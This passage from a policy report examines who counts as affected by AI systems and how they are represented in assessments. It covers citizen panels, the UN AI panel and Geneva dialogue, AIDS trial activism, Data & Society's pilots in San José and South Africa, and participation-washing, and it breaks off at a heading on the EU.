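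An AI assessor that reads a company's safety procedures could miss harm to teenagers for the same reason, but it could still help measure that harm if a government gave it a different task. With the access the FRONTIER Act provides, an IVO could check that a company's published usage figures include all its users. Such a check might have caught Facebook's omission of half its American users before researchers relied on the data. The IVO could also count harmful conversations in every company's logs the same way, so the public would not have to rely on each company's own count. It would not have to decide whether a chatbot is safe for either task, so it would have less to gain from pleasing the company.

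## Who counts as affected, and who can speak for them?

Before an assessor with access to every company's logs could count harmful conversations, someone would have to decide which harms to count, and among which people. Affected communities, the people whose lives an AI system changes whether or not they use it or chose it, have a strong claim to take part in that decision. But they are too numerous to all attend a meeting, and organisers disagree, often without saying so, about whom to invite.

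### Four tests for a seat

Suppose a retail chain receives 10,000 applications a year for 500 jobs. Software scores the applicants' CVs and recorded video interviews, and recruiters meet only the 1,500 highest scorers. A contractor in another country employed labellers to rate the example interviews used to train the software. The chain, the software's maker and the city government want to assess together whether the software treats people fairly, and they have to choose whom to invite to take part.

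The partners could invite people who are exposed to harm, such as an applicant rejected because of a faulty score, a labeller who spent months rating strangers' faces for low pay, or a woman with a stammer who decided not to apply after reading that software would score her speech. This test fits most people's sense of justice, but the partners have to choose their members before the study has shown who was harmed. Harm also spreads indirectly to many others, including the rejected applicant's children and the shops where she would have spent her wages. Political theorists call the idea behind this test the all-affected principle. One of them, Robert Goodin, has argued that applying it consistently would mean giving nearly everybody a say in nearly everything.

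A narrower test is whether the software made a decision about the person. By this test, all 10,000 applicants count as affected, including the 500 who got jobs, and the chain already has a list of the applicants. The labellers and the woman with the stammer do not count.

Leaving out people who give up can change an assessment's findings as well as who takes part in it. Suppose 1,000 non-disabled people apply for a job and the software selects 250 of them (25%). Of 200 disabled people who start an application, 100 give up at the video interview, and the software selects 22 of the 100 who finish. The impact ratio used in New York's hiring audits would be 0.22 ÷ 0.25 = 0.88, above the usual warning line of 0.8. If the auditor also counts the 100 who gave up, the ratio is 0.11 ÷ 0.25 = 0.44.

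The partners could instead invite people with the knowledge the study needs. Recruiters, the maker's engineers, employment lawyers and psychologists who study hiring would qualify. The labellers should too, because they know which examples their instructions handled badly, though organisers seldom think to ask them. Most rejected applicants would not qualify, because they know only that they received a standard email. The weakness of this test is that the organiser decides which knowledge matters. NIST, for example, asks its consortium's members for technical expertise and does not admit individuals.

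The last test is whether someone can act on the findings. The chain can stop using the software, its maker can change it, and the city can write rules. Without them the study may change nothing. But in most countries the people the software might harm have no such power. Germany is a partial exception, because a works council, elected by a firm's employees, must approve the firm's guidelines for selecting new staff, including any that AI helps to draw up. Applicants still have no veto, since the council represents only people who already work there.

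| | Exposed to harm? | Subject to the software's decision? | Has knowledge the study needs? | Can act on the findings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected applicant | Yes | Yes | Mostly about their own case | No |
| Applicant who got a job | Probably not | Yes | Mostly about their own case | No |
| Person who was put off applying | Yes | No | Yes, about what put them off | No |
| Data labeller | Yes | No | Yes, about the examples | No |
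| Recruiter | Perhaps, if the software replaces them | No | Yes | A little |
| Software maker | Only to lost sales | No | Yes | Yes |
| Retail chain | Only to lawsuits and bad hires | No | Yes | Yes |

An organiser who chooses participants only for their knowledge and power will invite only the chain, the maker and some recruiters, without any bad intent. Tech Policy Press' *Beyond the Facade* argues that communities disproportionately harmed by a system should be able to halt it. On that view, a partnership should give affected people power rather than require them to have it before they are invited.

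People whom hiring software helps are affected too. If recruiters used to reject every applicant without a degree, and the software now gets some of them interviews, removing it would hurt those applicants. A partnership that invited only people the software had harmed would probably not hear from them. Somebody therefore has to speak for applicants as a whole, which raises the question of how to choose that person.

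### Three ways to choose representatives

#### Existing organisations

A union can claim to speak for its members because they elect its leaders, pay for its work and can leave. It has staff who can read a technical report, and it can campaign afterwards if the other partners ignore the findings. Governments find organisations easy to invite, and international comparisons encourage it. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026), for example, scores countries partly on whether the government has ways of including civil society organisations in AI policy.

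Representation typically fails when an organisation speaks for its members or funders but others assume it speaks for the whole group. Only about one US worker in ten belongs to a union. A staff union at the retail chain would include none of the rejected applicants, and its members' interests may differ from theirs. Funding is a further problem for patient groups. A 2017 study of 104 large American patient organisations found that at least 83% received funding from drug, device or biotechnology companies. Carnegie Council's *Five Challenges with Multistakeholder Initiatives on AI* warns that an initiative can look varied even though several of its members are promoting the same position.

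#### Randomly selected citizens

The organisers of a citizens' panel invite people at random, then choose among those who accept so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, region and education. The members have no organisation to defend, and they claim to speak for the public because they resemble it. If they reach a conclusion after several days of evidence and discussion, the rest of the public might well have reached it too, given the same time.

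Whoever sets the agenda and picks the speakers can steer the result. Petit and Oleart (2026) sat in on two panels and concluded in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* that this had happened. The European Commission held one in 2023 on virtual worlds. Belgium held the other, on AI, in 2024 while it chaired the meetings of EU governments, and brought 60 randomly chosen people to Brussels for three weekends. Both panels largely supported what the EU was already doing, such as investing in new technology and forming public-private partnerships. Petit and Oleart call this "citizenwashing", a form of participation-washing, which means consulting people for appearance with no real chance that their views will change the decision. They add that random selection sidelines unions and civil society groups, the participants most likely to challenge how an organiser has framed a question.

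A strength of Petit and Oleart's study is that they watched the sessions closely. But a panel that agrees with government policy may not have been steered towards it, and they accept that agreement alone is not a problem. The organisers could have tested for steering by giving half the participants a briefing written by the policy's critics and comparing the two halves' recommendations.

A small random panel is likely to miss small groups. If a system harms 1% of the population, a panel of 60 has about a 55% chance (0.99⁶⁰) of including none of the people harmed. The panel can still hear from them as witnesses, but the organiser chooses the witnesses.

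#### People with direct experience

An organiser can also recruit people because of what has happened to them. The woman with the stammer can explain why she closed the application form, but a union official or a randomly chosen citizen probably wouldn't know. The Human Line Project's reports of harm from chatbots came from people who had experienced it or from those close to them.

But nobody elected these people, and others with the same experience may disagree with them. Organisers also tend to pick people who are articulate, available and not too angry. The worst affected may be too ill or too busy to come, or may have died. Hubbard, in *The Ecosystem of Deliberative Technologies for Public Input*, describes a similar bias in digital tools, surveys and public meetings, which can leave out people who lack the time, money or skills to take part. Organisers may also take people's stories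 and give them nothing in return. *Going public* (2023) pointed to earlier research on such extractive practices, and found very little research on public participation in commercial AI companies.

### What AI companies did with public forums

Since then, several AI companies have consulted large numbers of people. Meta held some of the largest forums, using a method from Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Participants answer a survey, read a briefing, discuss it in small online groups, question experts and answer the survey again. The second survey shows what people think once they know more about the subject.

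In December 2022 Meta brought together more than 6,000 people in 32 countries to discuss bullying in virtual reality. In October 2023 it asked 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States about chatbots. Majorities accepted chatbots using past conversations and behaving like humans, as long as users knew. Meta published the results and said they would inform its work, but it had not promised to follow them, so it is difficult to trace any particular product decision to what participants said.

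Support for human-like chatbots was convenient for Meta, which was building them, but it may also be what well-informed people in those countries think. Meta chose the subject, however, and Tech Policy Press' *Meeting the Paris Summit Goal for More Inclusive AI* points out that companies largely decide for themselves who gets involved in developing AI. A paper by Malkin and Alnemr, summarised in The Living Library's *Big Tech Driven Deliberative Projects*, examines who commissioned such forums and why, as well as their outcomes.

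In 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project, a US non-profit, worked with Anthropic to collect the views of about 1,000 Americans on Polis, a website where people write short statements and vote on one another's. The software groups participants who vote alike and identifies statements that every group supports. The participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic turned the most popular statements into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model, and found that about half of it overlapped with the one the company had written itself.

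Anthropic trained an experimental model on the public's version of the constitution but kept its own version for the models it sold. In March 2024, it added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. The change was small, but anyone can trace it from the exercise to the company's documents. The participants were all Americans, and the organisers had looked for people with some familiarity with AI, so the exercise left out many people who are affected by AI but don't use it.

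The Collective Intelligence Project has since asked similar questions in its Global Dialogues, each with about 1,000 people from more than 60 countries. It publishes the data for anyone to use. Participants come from online survey panels, which leave out people without reliable internet access. No company has to respond to the results.

### Children and workers

Children fit badly into all three ways of choosing representatives. Few belong to an organisation they control, most random panels recruit adults, and a child with direct experience usually needs a parent's permission to take part. Parents therefore tend to speak for them. This often works, but a teenager may talk to a chatbot because she cannot talk to her parents. If a partnership asked parents whether companies should let them read such conversations, many would probably say yes, and the teenagers who most needed privacy would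 lose it.

The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child gives children the right to be heard on matters that affect them, and to have their views given weight according to their age and maturity. A partnership could reasonably ask 15-year-olds about privacy and rely more on adults to judge long-term risks. It should also keep in mind that a 13-year-old who joins a five-year study will be an adult when it ends.

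Workers have organisations that can speak for them. A warehouse worker who criticises a scheduling system in front of her manager risks her job, so a union official may be able to speak more freely than she can. AI also affects people who have no employer to negotiate with. The young Americans whose employment has fallen behind their peers' cannot negotiate with firms that never hired them, and a translator who loses a publisher's work may be a freelancer.

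Data labellers are even harder to represent, because they usually work for contractors, often in a different country from the AI company, and many have signed confidentiality agreements. In May 2023 more than 150 people in Nairobi who had labelled data or moderated content for products such as Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT agreed to form a union. Reuel and colleagues found no outside results on labellers' working conditions. A partnership that wanted to study the subject could start by inviting a union like that one, though the union would speak for only a small part of a workforce spread over many countries.

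### Who speaks for people in poorer countries?

In international meetings, governments usually speak for the people of poorer countries. At a UN meeting on AI in Geneva in July 2026, the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom in its statement, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). The EU, Australia and Uruguay did mention human rights in theirs. Uruguay belongs to the bloc and had spoken for it at the UN earlier that year, so a joint statement can conceal differences between members. EJIL: Talk! found that the theme most countries shared was access to AI technology.

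In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) of the Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research group, question the assumption that more access to AI is always good. They point out that power is unequal within countries as well as between them. For example, a government that buys software to detect benefit fraud is a poor representative of people who lose their benefits because of it. But the Digital Futures Lab is unelected, and a farmer who has never had reliable advice about her crops may care more about access than its researchers do. Settling this disagreement would require asking many farmers.

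#### The UN's scientific panel

The UN has tried to give every region a part in assessing AI. On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel to review the evidence and an annual Global Dialogue in which governments and others discuss it.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, 19 women and 21 men, with no more than two of any nationality. They have backgrounds in universities, companies, civil society and the technical community. According to the UN, an open call from September to October 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. The Secretary-General then recommended the 40 for their expertise, while seeking a balance of disciplines, regions and sexes. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed them to three-year terms by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against, according to Digital Watch's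 *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The United States called the panel an "overreach" of the UN's mandate.

Members serve in a personal capacity, so they are not meant to take instructions from a government or employer. They must disclose interests that could cause a conflict, and the UN does not review or approve their findings. But disclosure does not remove a conflict, and Ukraine abstained in the vote after raising concerns about an expert whom Russia had nominated. Serving in a personal capacity also means that members do not speak for anyone else. A member from Kenya has a seat because of her expertise, which is a sensible basis for a scientific panel, but Kenyans did not choose her and she does not represent them.

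The panel began work in March and published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. According to the UN (2026), the report covers seven areas, including the economy, human rights and child safety, and a full report will follow in 2027. The panel reviews existing research and does not collect its own data, so if nobody has studied how AI affects speakers of a minority language, it can point out the gap but cannot fill it. It may consult outside experts informally, but it has no formal way to hear from affected people.

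#### The Geneva dialogue

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The UN reports more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries. EJIL: Talk! reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 countries, perhaps because it counted differently. Organisers received 1,532 written submissions from organisations and individuals beforehand. More than half came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent the largest share, which Aneja and Gupta welcome. The two continents have nearly four-fifths of the world's people, so they were probably still under-represented.

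Individuals could send in their views, but the UN's registration page ruled out attending "without formal organizational affiliation" and asked non-profits, universities and companies for a signed nomination letter. Some people from developing countries received help with travel costs, and the UN lists the ASEAN Foundation, two German political foundations and the Slovak foreign ministry as the contributors. Speaking time was also short. Three minutes for each of the 163 national delegations would have taken more than eight hours.

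The Dialogue does not negotiate or make rules. It ends with a summary by its two chairs, who in 2026 were the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. They reported broad agreement on four points, one of which was protecting human rights, and children in particular. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), from the Center on International Cooperation at New York University, explains that the presence of every country gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but also makes substantial agreement difficult. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, stayed largely outside the Dialogue.

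A meeting in Geneva on 8 July brought together 180 people to discuss what should come next. Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) counts 70 people from civil society, 39 from standards bodies and foundations, 24 academics, 19 government officials, 17 from industry and 11 from think tanks. It has no category for people who came because AI had affected them. One group of sessions concluded that international bodies had created places for discussion but not moved from "symbolic inclusion to actual agency for affected communities". Tech Policy Press' *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* reaches much the same conclusion about the summits that led to the New Delhi pledges.

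The most developed proposal for changing this is a "Citizens' Track". It comes from a white paper that University of Sheffield researchers wrote with Connected by Data, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the ISWE Foundation (University of Sheffield, *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN*, 2026). Supporters hope to help hundreds of communities hold their own assemblies on AI, which could range from short conversations to formal citizens' assemblies (Connected by Data, *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance*). Global bodies would set up "docking points", where they would have to make room to hear and consider the results (Connected by Data, *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*).

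Local assemblies could reach people who would never travel to Geneva or find an organisation to nominate them, but their results would be difficult to combine. If 300 assemblies in 60 countries discuss different questions in different ways, whoever summarises the results in a few pages will have much more influence than any single assembly. The organisers could reduce this problem by having every assembly answer a few identical questions and publishing the answers in full.

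The next Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its new chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must also hold talks between governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). Only governments will take part in those talks, so the wider group that spoke in Geneva may have less influence on the text than on the discussion.

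### Companies in international bodies

AI companies have a strong claim to a seat if the tests are knowledge and power. The Center on International Cooperation's *Engaged, But Not Married Yet* reports that companies developed nearly 90% of the most notable AI models in 2024, up from 60% a year earlier. Governments have the authority to make rules, but companies make most of the decisions that determine how AI behaves. Companies also already have access to governments at the highest level. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026), Finlay, who runs the Partnership on AI, described the table at the June 2026 G7 summit as set for heads of state and technology executives, "with the rest of the world looking on".

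The Center on International Cooperation followed its analysis with a paper on what to do about this. *Tech at the Table*, published on 16 September 2026, argues that companies already take part in international AI governance but that nobody has defined who should participate, why, how others will use their contributions, or what companies must answer for. The researchers surveyed 32 private-sector actors and found that they took part unevenly, faced inconsistent requirements, and had trouble turning international expectations into internal practice.

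The most surprising result, given that legislators often assume business opposes binding rules, was that the largest single group of respondents thought stronger mandatory accountability would improve outcomes for both their own organisations and the public. But there were only 32 respondents, so if the question had three possible answers, that group could have been as small as 12. Companies that answer a survey about international governance are also probably more sympathetic to it than those that ignore it, and a large company may favour rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. The paper acknowledges that its sample cannot establish what the private sector as a whole thinks.

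It proposes three design principles. Applied to a study of chatbots and teenagers' mental health, they might work as follows.

- **Role-based participation.** A company would take part in a defined role, for example as the holder of usage data. It would explain what its records can and cannot show, but it would not help to decide how much self-harm is acceptable.
- **Independently assessable reporting.** Outsiders would be able to check what the company reported. The New Delhi pledge on usage data has no such requirement.
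- **Structural accountability.** The partners would settle in advance what a company must answer for and what happens if it falls short, instead of arguing about it after a bad result.

These principles would make it harder for a company to turn its wealth into influence, but they depend on someone being able to refuse a company a seat. The UN's Dialogue has little power to do that, since it wants companies to attend and cannot compel them to. Nur Laiq, one of the paper's four co-authors, said in the Center on International Cooperation's *Governing the Machine* that working with the technology sector would need strict transparency and conflict-of-interest rules to avoid "institutional capture".

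It would also be worth asking the other participants, such as unions, charities and patient groups, whom they speak for, how those people chose them, and who pays for their work.

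## Does including affected people change the result?

Affected people can take part in an assessment without changing its result. The best evidence that they can change it comes from medicine. Around 1990, Americans with AIDS and their allies won places on the committees that planned federal drug trials, and researchers changed how they ran the trials. For AI, the evidence consists of a few small pilots, a survey of people who build AI systems, and some laws that are too new or too weak to have had much effect.

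### AIDS activists and drug trials

The FDA approved AZT, the first AIDS drug, in 1987. Joining a trial was often the only way to get a newer drug, and the entry rules were strict. Researchers wanted patients who were as alike as possible and took no other medicines, so that any difference between the groups would come from the drug being tested. Terry Sutton, an activist, wanted to join a trial of a drug that he hoped would save his sight. The researchers turned him away because he had already taken another drug for his eye infection.

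*The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) explains why activists thought such rules produced bad science as well as hardship. Some trials could not recruit enough patients. Some patients lied to get in or secretly took other medicines during the trial, so the data were less clean than the researchers believed.

More than 1,000 people protested at the FDA in 1988, and as many protested in 1990 at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for the public trials. The protests got officials' attention, but activists needed to understand the science to argue about the trials' entry rules, so some of them learned it. Mark Harrington, who had studied German art and film, stayed up one night listing the words he needed to understand. His list grew into a 50-page glossary for the protest group ACT UP. Brenda Lein took home a foot-high stack of papers on one treatment and read it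 about ten times before it made sense. Douglas Richman, a virologist, recalled that Harrington's first talk to the researchers was so inaccurate that he would have punished a medical student for it, but he later considered Harrington an important contributor.

The activists had other advantages. Researchers needed patients to enrol in trials and follow the rules, and activists could influence whether they did. Some doctors and statisticians already believed that trials should resemble ordinary medical practice, so the activists joined one side of an existing scientific argument. Most of the leading activists were also well-educated, middle-class white men, and their communities included many doctors and scientists.

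AIDS activists won several changes. Trials admitted a wider range of patients, including more women, minorities and drug users, and let them take other medicines. Activists became full voting members of the NIH committees that oversaw AIDS drug development and took part in the FDA's advisory meetings. The government widened its definition of AIDS to include conditions that affect women. In 1989, patients who could not join the trials of ddI, the next AIDS drug, began to receive it while the trials were still running. *AIDS and Objectivity*, an Issues in Science and Technology review of Epstein's later book, credits the conflicts over AZT with having "fundamentally transformed how the FDA operates".

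#### What the activists got wrong

Some treatments that activists fought for did not work. For example, "buyers' clubs" imported dextran sulfate from Japan until researchers found that the body hardly absorbs it when swallowed.

The activists' demand for faster approval is harder to judge. They pressed the FDA to accept early signs that a drug worked, such as a rise in CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. The FDA approved ddI in 1991 largely on that basis. Two years later, CD4 counts proved a poor stand-in for survival in Concorde, a British and French trial of about 1,750 people who had HIV but no symptoms. Early treatment with AZT raised their counts but did not lengthen their lives over three years.

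Epstein reports that some leading activists then moved back towards stricter trials because they wanted reliable evidence. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group, which Harrington had joined, asked the FDA to require a large trial before approving saquinavir, the first of a new class of drugs. Other activists were furious. The FDA approved saquinavir quickly in 1995, and combinations including drugs of this class soon cut AIDS deaths sharply. Like the researchers, the activists who wanted speed were wrong about some drugs and right about others.

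Becoming experts also separated the leaders from other patients. One former activist told Epstein (1996), "I never represented people with AIDS. I represented activists." In *Impure Science*, Epstein argues more generally that experts' ways of thinking change the laypeople who work with them.

People affected by AI lack the activists' strongest advantage, which was that a drug trial cannot run without patients. A company can score job applicants or release a chatbot without the cooperation of anyone who might object. The activists also dealt with public committees that were planning the next trial, so they could argue for specific changes to the plan. Most people affected by AI would struggle to find a committee like that.

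### Three pilots with AI systems

Data & Society, a US research institute, set up its Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab in May 2023 to find out how affected people could take part in algorithmic impact assessments. The lab ran three pilots, with a city, a charity and a company. It had no comparison cases of similar organisations that consulted no one. Its own researchers wrote the accounts of the pilots, but they were frank about how little changed.

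#### Street cameras in San José

Between December 2023 and July 2024, San José, California, tested whether four companies' software could find potholes, dumped rubbish and illegally parked cars in footage from cameras on city vehicles. The tests took place mainly in one district. The companies also trained their software to spot tents and vehicles that people were living in.

The city's privacy office worked with the lab to collect residents' views before the city decided whether to use the technology more widely. Most residents who spoke to the lab worked for immigrant rights, and the city separately approached groups that represent homeless people. Many residents feared the city would use the system to punish people living in vehicles, and asked whether the city was doing enough about high rents and long waits for shelter.

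The Guardian then put the pilot on its front page, and the public reacted fiercely. According to Young and Kneese (2025), in *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, the city shifted its focus from tents and lived-in vehicles to road safety, which residents had named as a priority during the assessment. Young and Kneese credit the newspaper with getting the city to act, although residents had raised many of the article's concerns in the assessment. City staff told the researchers that an earlier, public assessment could have answered some of the article's criticisms.

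The city may have had other reasons. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Road Safety Conditions Pilot in California Using Computer Vision and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the city dropped the detection of encampments because of limited capacity as well as privacy concerns. It also reports that the software was 97% accurate for potholes but only 12.5% accurate for lived-in vehicles. A detector that inaccurate would be of little use to a city even if nobody objected to it.

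It is also unclear how far the city retreated. The City of San José's *San José AI Road Safety Pilot Data Shows 97% Accuracy* (2025), a press release from more than a year after the Guardian article, still lists lived-in vehicles among those the system is trained to spot, though this may describe only the original pilot. Fortune (2025) reports that the city is now extending the cameras to parking enforcement vehicles, which will not reassure residents who worried about enforcement. The City of San José's *Data Usage Protocols & Public Comment* forbids the city from using the pilot's data to identify anyone or investigate immigration status, but the police may ask for stored footage.

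#### A chatbot for survivors of violence in South Africa

Kwanele, a South African charity now called Gender Rights in Tech, helps survivors of gender-based violence report it and seek justice. Its staff could not answer every message, especially at night, so it developed Zuzi, a chatbot based on GPT-4 that explains legal options. From November 2023 to February 2024 the lab assessed Zuzi with the charity and the Mozilla Foundation.

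Data & Society's *Pilot 2 Case Report* (2025) lists 27 participants, including eight social workers and service providers, six survivors, two police officers and seven AI researchers and students. In a two-hour workshop, they imagined what a fictional survivor called "T" might ask Zuzi and what could go wrong. Using a character let people draw on painful experiences without having to describe their own. In a second workshop, they tried Zuzi and wrote more scenarios.

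They found problems that a standard test of legal answers would probably miss:

- An abuser might read the conversation on a shared phone, or notice that the survivor was using the phone more.
- Zuzi told users not to share personal details and then asked for their location.
- Its advice to "talk to someone you trust" seemed condescending to people who had nobody to trust or who depended on their abuser for money.
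- One person felt that its questions resembled a police interrogation.
- It misunderstood local slang and differences between regional legal systems.

Some participants liked the chatbot, and one compared it to an older sister with legal knowledge. Others doubted that a chatbot was right for this purpose.

Kwanele promised modest changes, such as better definitions of abuse and consent, and considered asking for less location data, but it made no formal changes during the assessment. The charity mainly wanted suggestions its developers could use to improve the chatbot, and the lab thought Kwanele may have been unprepared to consider whether to use a chatbot at all. The lab held the workshops in English and did not consult children or survivors in remote areas, although many of the scenarios involved children in crisis.

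#### A spiritual wellness chatbot in San Francisco

A company that sells consultations with psychics and life coaches was developing Zenith, a chatbot for young people that offered tarot readings, astrology and relationship advice through several artificial personalities. Data & Society's *Pilot 3 Case Report* (2025) describes online workshops in which 28 undergraduates, most of them media studies students, tried to find the chatbot's weaknesses.

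The students worried that users would come to depend on Zenith, use it in place of friends or professionals, and get poor help if they mentioned self-harm or abuse. They also asked who could see their conversations. Yet they were often more comfortable telling private things to the chatbot than to a stranger, which makes these risks more serious.

The company treated the workshops as user testing. It continued to refine the personalities and planned to unlock new ones over time to keep people using the chatbot, despite the students' concern about dependency. Zenith's product manager found the assessment useful because staff could cite its professional documentation of the risks in internal arguments, but management still wanted a quick launch. The workshops included no younger teenagers and none of the company's psychics, whose work Zenith might replace.

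### A toolkit for public agencies

The lab worked with the GovAI Coalition, a network of US public agencies in which San José has a leading role, to turn these pilots into Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit*, dated May 2026. The toolkit is for staff without a large technical team who are considering an AI system or already trying one out. They can use it at any stage, from defining the problem to responding to a public controversy, but preferably at the beginning.

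1. Staff list the people the system could affect, especially groups that the organisation's technology decisions usually leave out, and contact community organisations that work with them.
2. They hold a 90-minute introduction to AI with each organisation.
3. In another session, they describe the planned system for about ten minutes and spend an hour hearing people's hopes, questions and concerns.
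4. They analyse their notes with a template and identify the main risks and gaps.
5. They write a report, ideally publish it, and share it with the people who took part.

The toolkit includes slides, scripts and consent forms in English and Spanish. It also tells staff to budget for gift cards for participants, a fee for each community organisation, interpreters and childcare. Data & Society's *Our Impact* reports that the lab's materials have reached more than 900 government bodies, but that figure does not show how many have carried out an assessment.

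The toolkit states that it does not measure how much a system changes people's lives, but it could help researchers decide what to measure. For example, a session with teenagers might reveal that they use chatbots mostly at night or hide the conversations from their parents, and researchers could then include those points in the self-harm study. However, the agency does not have to follow the participants' advice.

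### The Ada Lovelace Institute's design for the NHS

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, tried to give patients more influence by linking their views to developers' access to medical scans. Britain's National Health Service (NHS) planned a National Medical Imaging Platform, a large collection of scans that companies and researchers could use to train AI. In February 2022 the institute published an assessment that developers would have to complete before receiving any scans.

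A developer would first assess in writing who its system might help or harm. NHS staff would remove unsuitable applications, and the remaining developers would discuss their plans with patients and members of the public in a workshop. Each developer would then revise its assessment, and a data access committee would read it before deciding whether to release the scans. The NHS would publish the assessments, and developers would update them as their systems changed.

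| Decision | Federal AIDS trials after 1990 | San José cameras | NHS imaging design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Committees on which activists had votes | City council and staff | The developer, then patients in a workshop |
| Money | US government | The city, with a foundation grant for the second phase | NHS, for the workshops |
| Data | Researchers | The city and its software suppliers | NHS |
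| Method | The same committees | City staff for accuracy, the lab for community sessions | A standard form and workshop |
| Review | Government committees and FDA advisers, with activists present | City staff | Data access committee |
| Publication | Researchers, in journals | The city and the lab, separately | NHS |
| Action | The FDA approves or rejects the drug | The city decides, and can ignore residents | The committee can refuse to release the scans |

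The patients could not veto an application, but the committee could, and it would have known what the patients thought. A developer would therefore have had a strong reason to answer them, whereas Kwanele and Zenith's owner had no such reason.

The NHS announced a trial of the design, which the government described as a world first. But the platform does not appear to have opened to developers, and the NHS does not seem to have published any results. Without the scans to offer, the design lost the feature that made it promising. Nobody knows whether the committee would have refused a well-known company because patients disliked its answers.

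### What the guidance recommends and what companies do

Official guidance strongly favours participation. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) analysed 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including governments, the OECD and civil society groups, and found five reasons for involving people outside the developer. Twenty-six organisations wanted to shift some power over decisions to the people affected, and 26 wanted to better understand the setting where a system would be used. Twenty-two hoped to anticipate risks, 16 to increase public understanding and trust, and 15 to let outsiders monitor the system.

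The researchers then surveyed 130 people who work on AI, most of them recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each answered questions about a particular system. Ten also gave interviews of about an hour.

| | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Involved typical users | 58% |
| Involved experts in the system's field | 23% |
| Thought their system affected people who do not use it | 32% |
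| Involved such people | 11% |
| Thought their system affected the general public | 28% |
| Involved the general public | 4% |
| Wanted to understand stakeholders' needs | 58% |
| Wanted to give people a say in systems that affect them | 11% |

In a sample of 130, 4% is about five people and 28% is about 36. Even if all five were among the 36 who worked on systems that affect the public, only about one in seven of those systems involved members of the public.

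Timing was as much of a problem as numbers. Most respondents who involved outsiders did so to test a prototype or an interface, after the developers had decided what the system was for. None of the ten interviewees had chosen a system's purpose together with its users or other people it would affect. Eight said outsiders' input could conflict with their company's commercial interests. One had reported serious risks to a vulnerable group and said managers acted only "when it's bad press and it's gonna affect our numbers".

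The respondents described their own practices and nobody checked their answers. They volunteered, and the interviewees seemed unusually keen on participation, so the true figures across the industry may be lower. Kallina and colleagues also asked mostly about involvement in building a system, and a company that ignores the public during development could still take part in a good study of the system's effects later.

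### Participation-washing

People worried about participation-washing, or consultation for appearance, before AI. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, a former US government adviser, arranged forms of participation on a ladder with eight rungs, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. She placed consultation in the middle and called it tokenism if nobody had to act on the answers.

An outsider can look for signs of participation-washing. One is timing, since people who first see a system a week before its launch can change little besides its wording. Another is whether the organiser said beforehand what it would do with the answers. Publishing participants' recommendations next to the eventual decisions also helps, because a critical workshop is then much harder to describe as support. By these signs, Zenith's owner came close to participation-washing, although the product manager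 seems to have wanted real criticism. Kwanele's problem was different, as it had limited resources and had already built its chatbot.

Participation-washing can leave people worse off than no consultation. The organiser can cite a workshop as evidence of public support, and participants who see no result may refuse the next invitation. In Data & Society's *The Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* (2024), the lab's researchers ask whether their own presence reduces harm or gives harmful systems a stamp of approval. Some partners told them that their presence had helped staff slow a project down or say no.

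#### Law, pay and training

Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* concludes that an assessment's findings have influence when there is outside pressure, such as news coverage or a legal requirement. The survey supports this. Only 28% of respondents involved outsiders to meet legal requirements, but those who did ranked that reason second in importance on average. Both pieces of evidence rely on self-reports, and the San José evidence comes from a single city.

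The main reason to pay participants is to include people who could not otherwise spare the time. The AIDS activists worked largely without pay, which is one reason relatively privileged men became their leaders. No study seems to have compared paid and unpaid participants in otherwise similar AI assessments.

How much training participants need depends on what they do. The lab found that people needed no technical knowledge to question a system's purpose or predict its harms, and the survivors who tested Zuzi had no trouble doing so. But arguing about a study's comparison group, as Harrington did about trial rules, takes months of learning and access to researchers willing to explain, so a 90-minute introduction to AI is not nearly enough.

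### What the law requires

| | Who must assess? | Must they consult affected people? | What can affected people do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Federal departments that automate decisions about people | No, but consultation can improve the score | Read the published result |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies and some companies that use high-risk AI, from 2 December 2027 | No, only a suggestion | Complain to a national authority |
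| US National Environmental Policy Act | Federal agencies planning projects with significant environmental effects | Yes, they must ask for comments | Comment, and sue if the assessment is inadequate |

#### Canada

Since 2020, Canadian federal departments have had to complete a questionnaire before they use software to make, or help make, decisions about people, such as whether to grant a visa. The answers produce a score that places the system in one of four impact levels. Higher levels bring stricter duties, such as outside review and a human decision-maker. Departments must publish the results.

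The questionnaire asks whether a department has consulted people inside and outside government, and answering yes raises its score for reducing risk. If that score reaches 80% of the maximum, the system's impact score falls by 15%. This gives the department a small incentive to consult, but it can earn most of the points through other measures, such as testing its data and protecting privacy. It can also answer yes after speaking only to academics or industry, without consulting anyone the system will affect.

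#### The European Union

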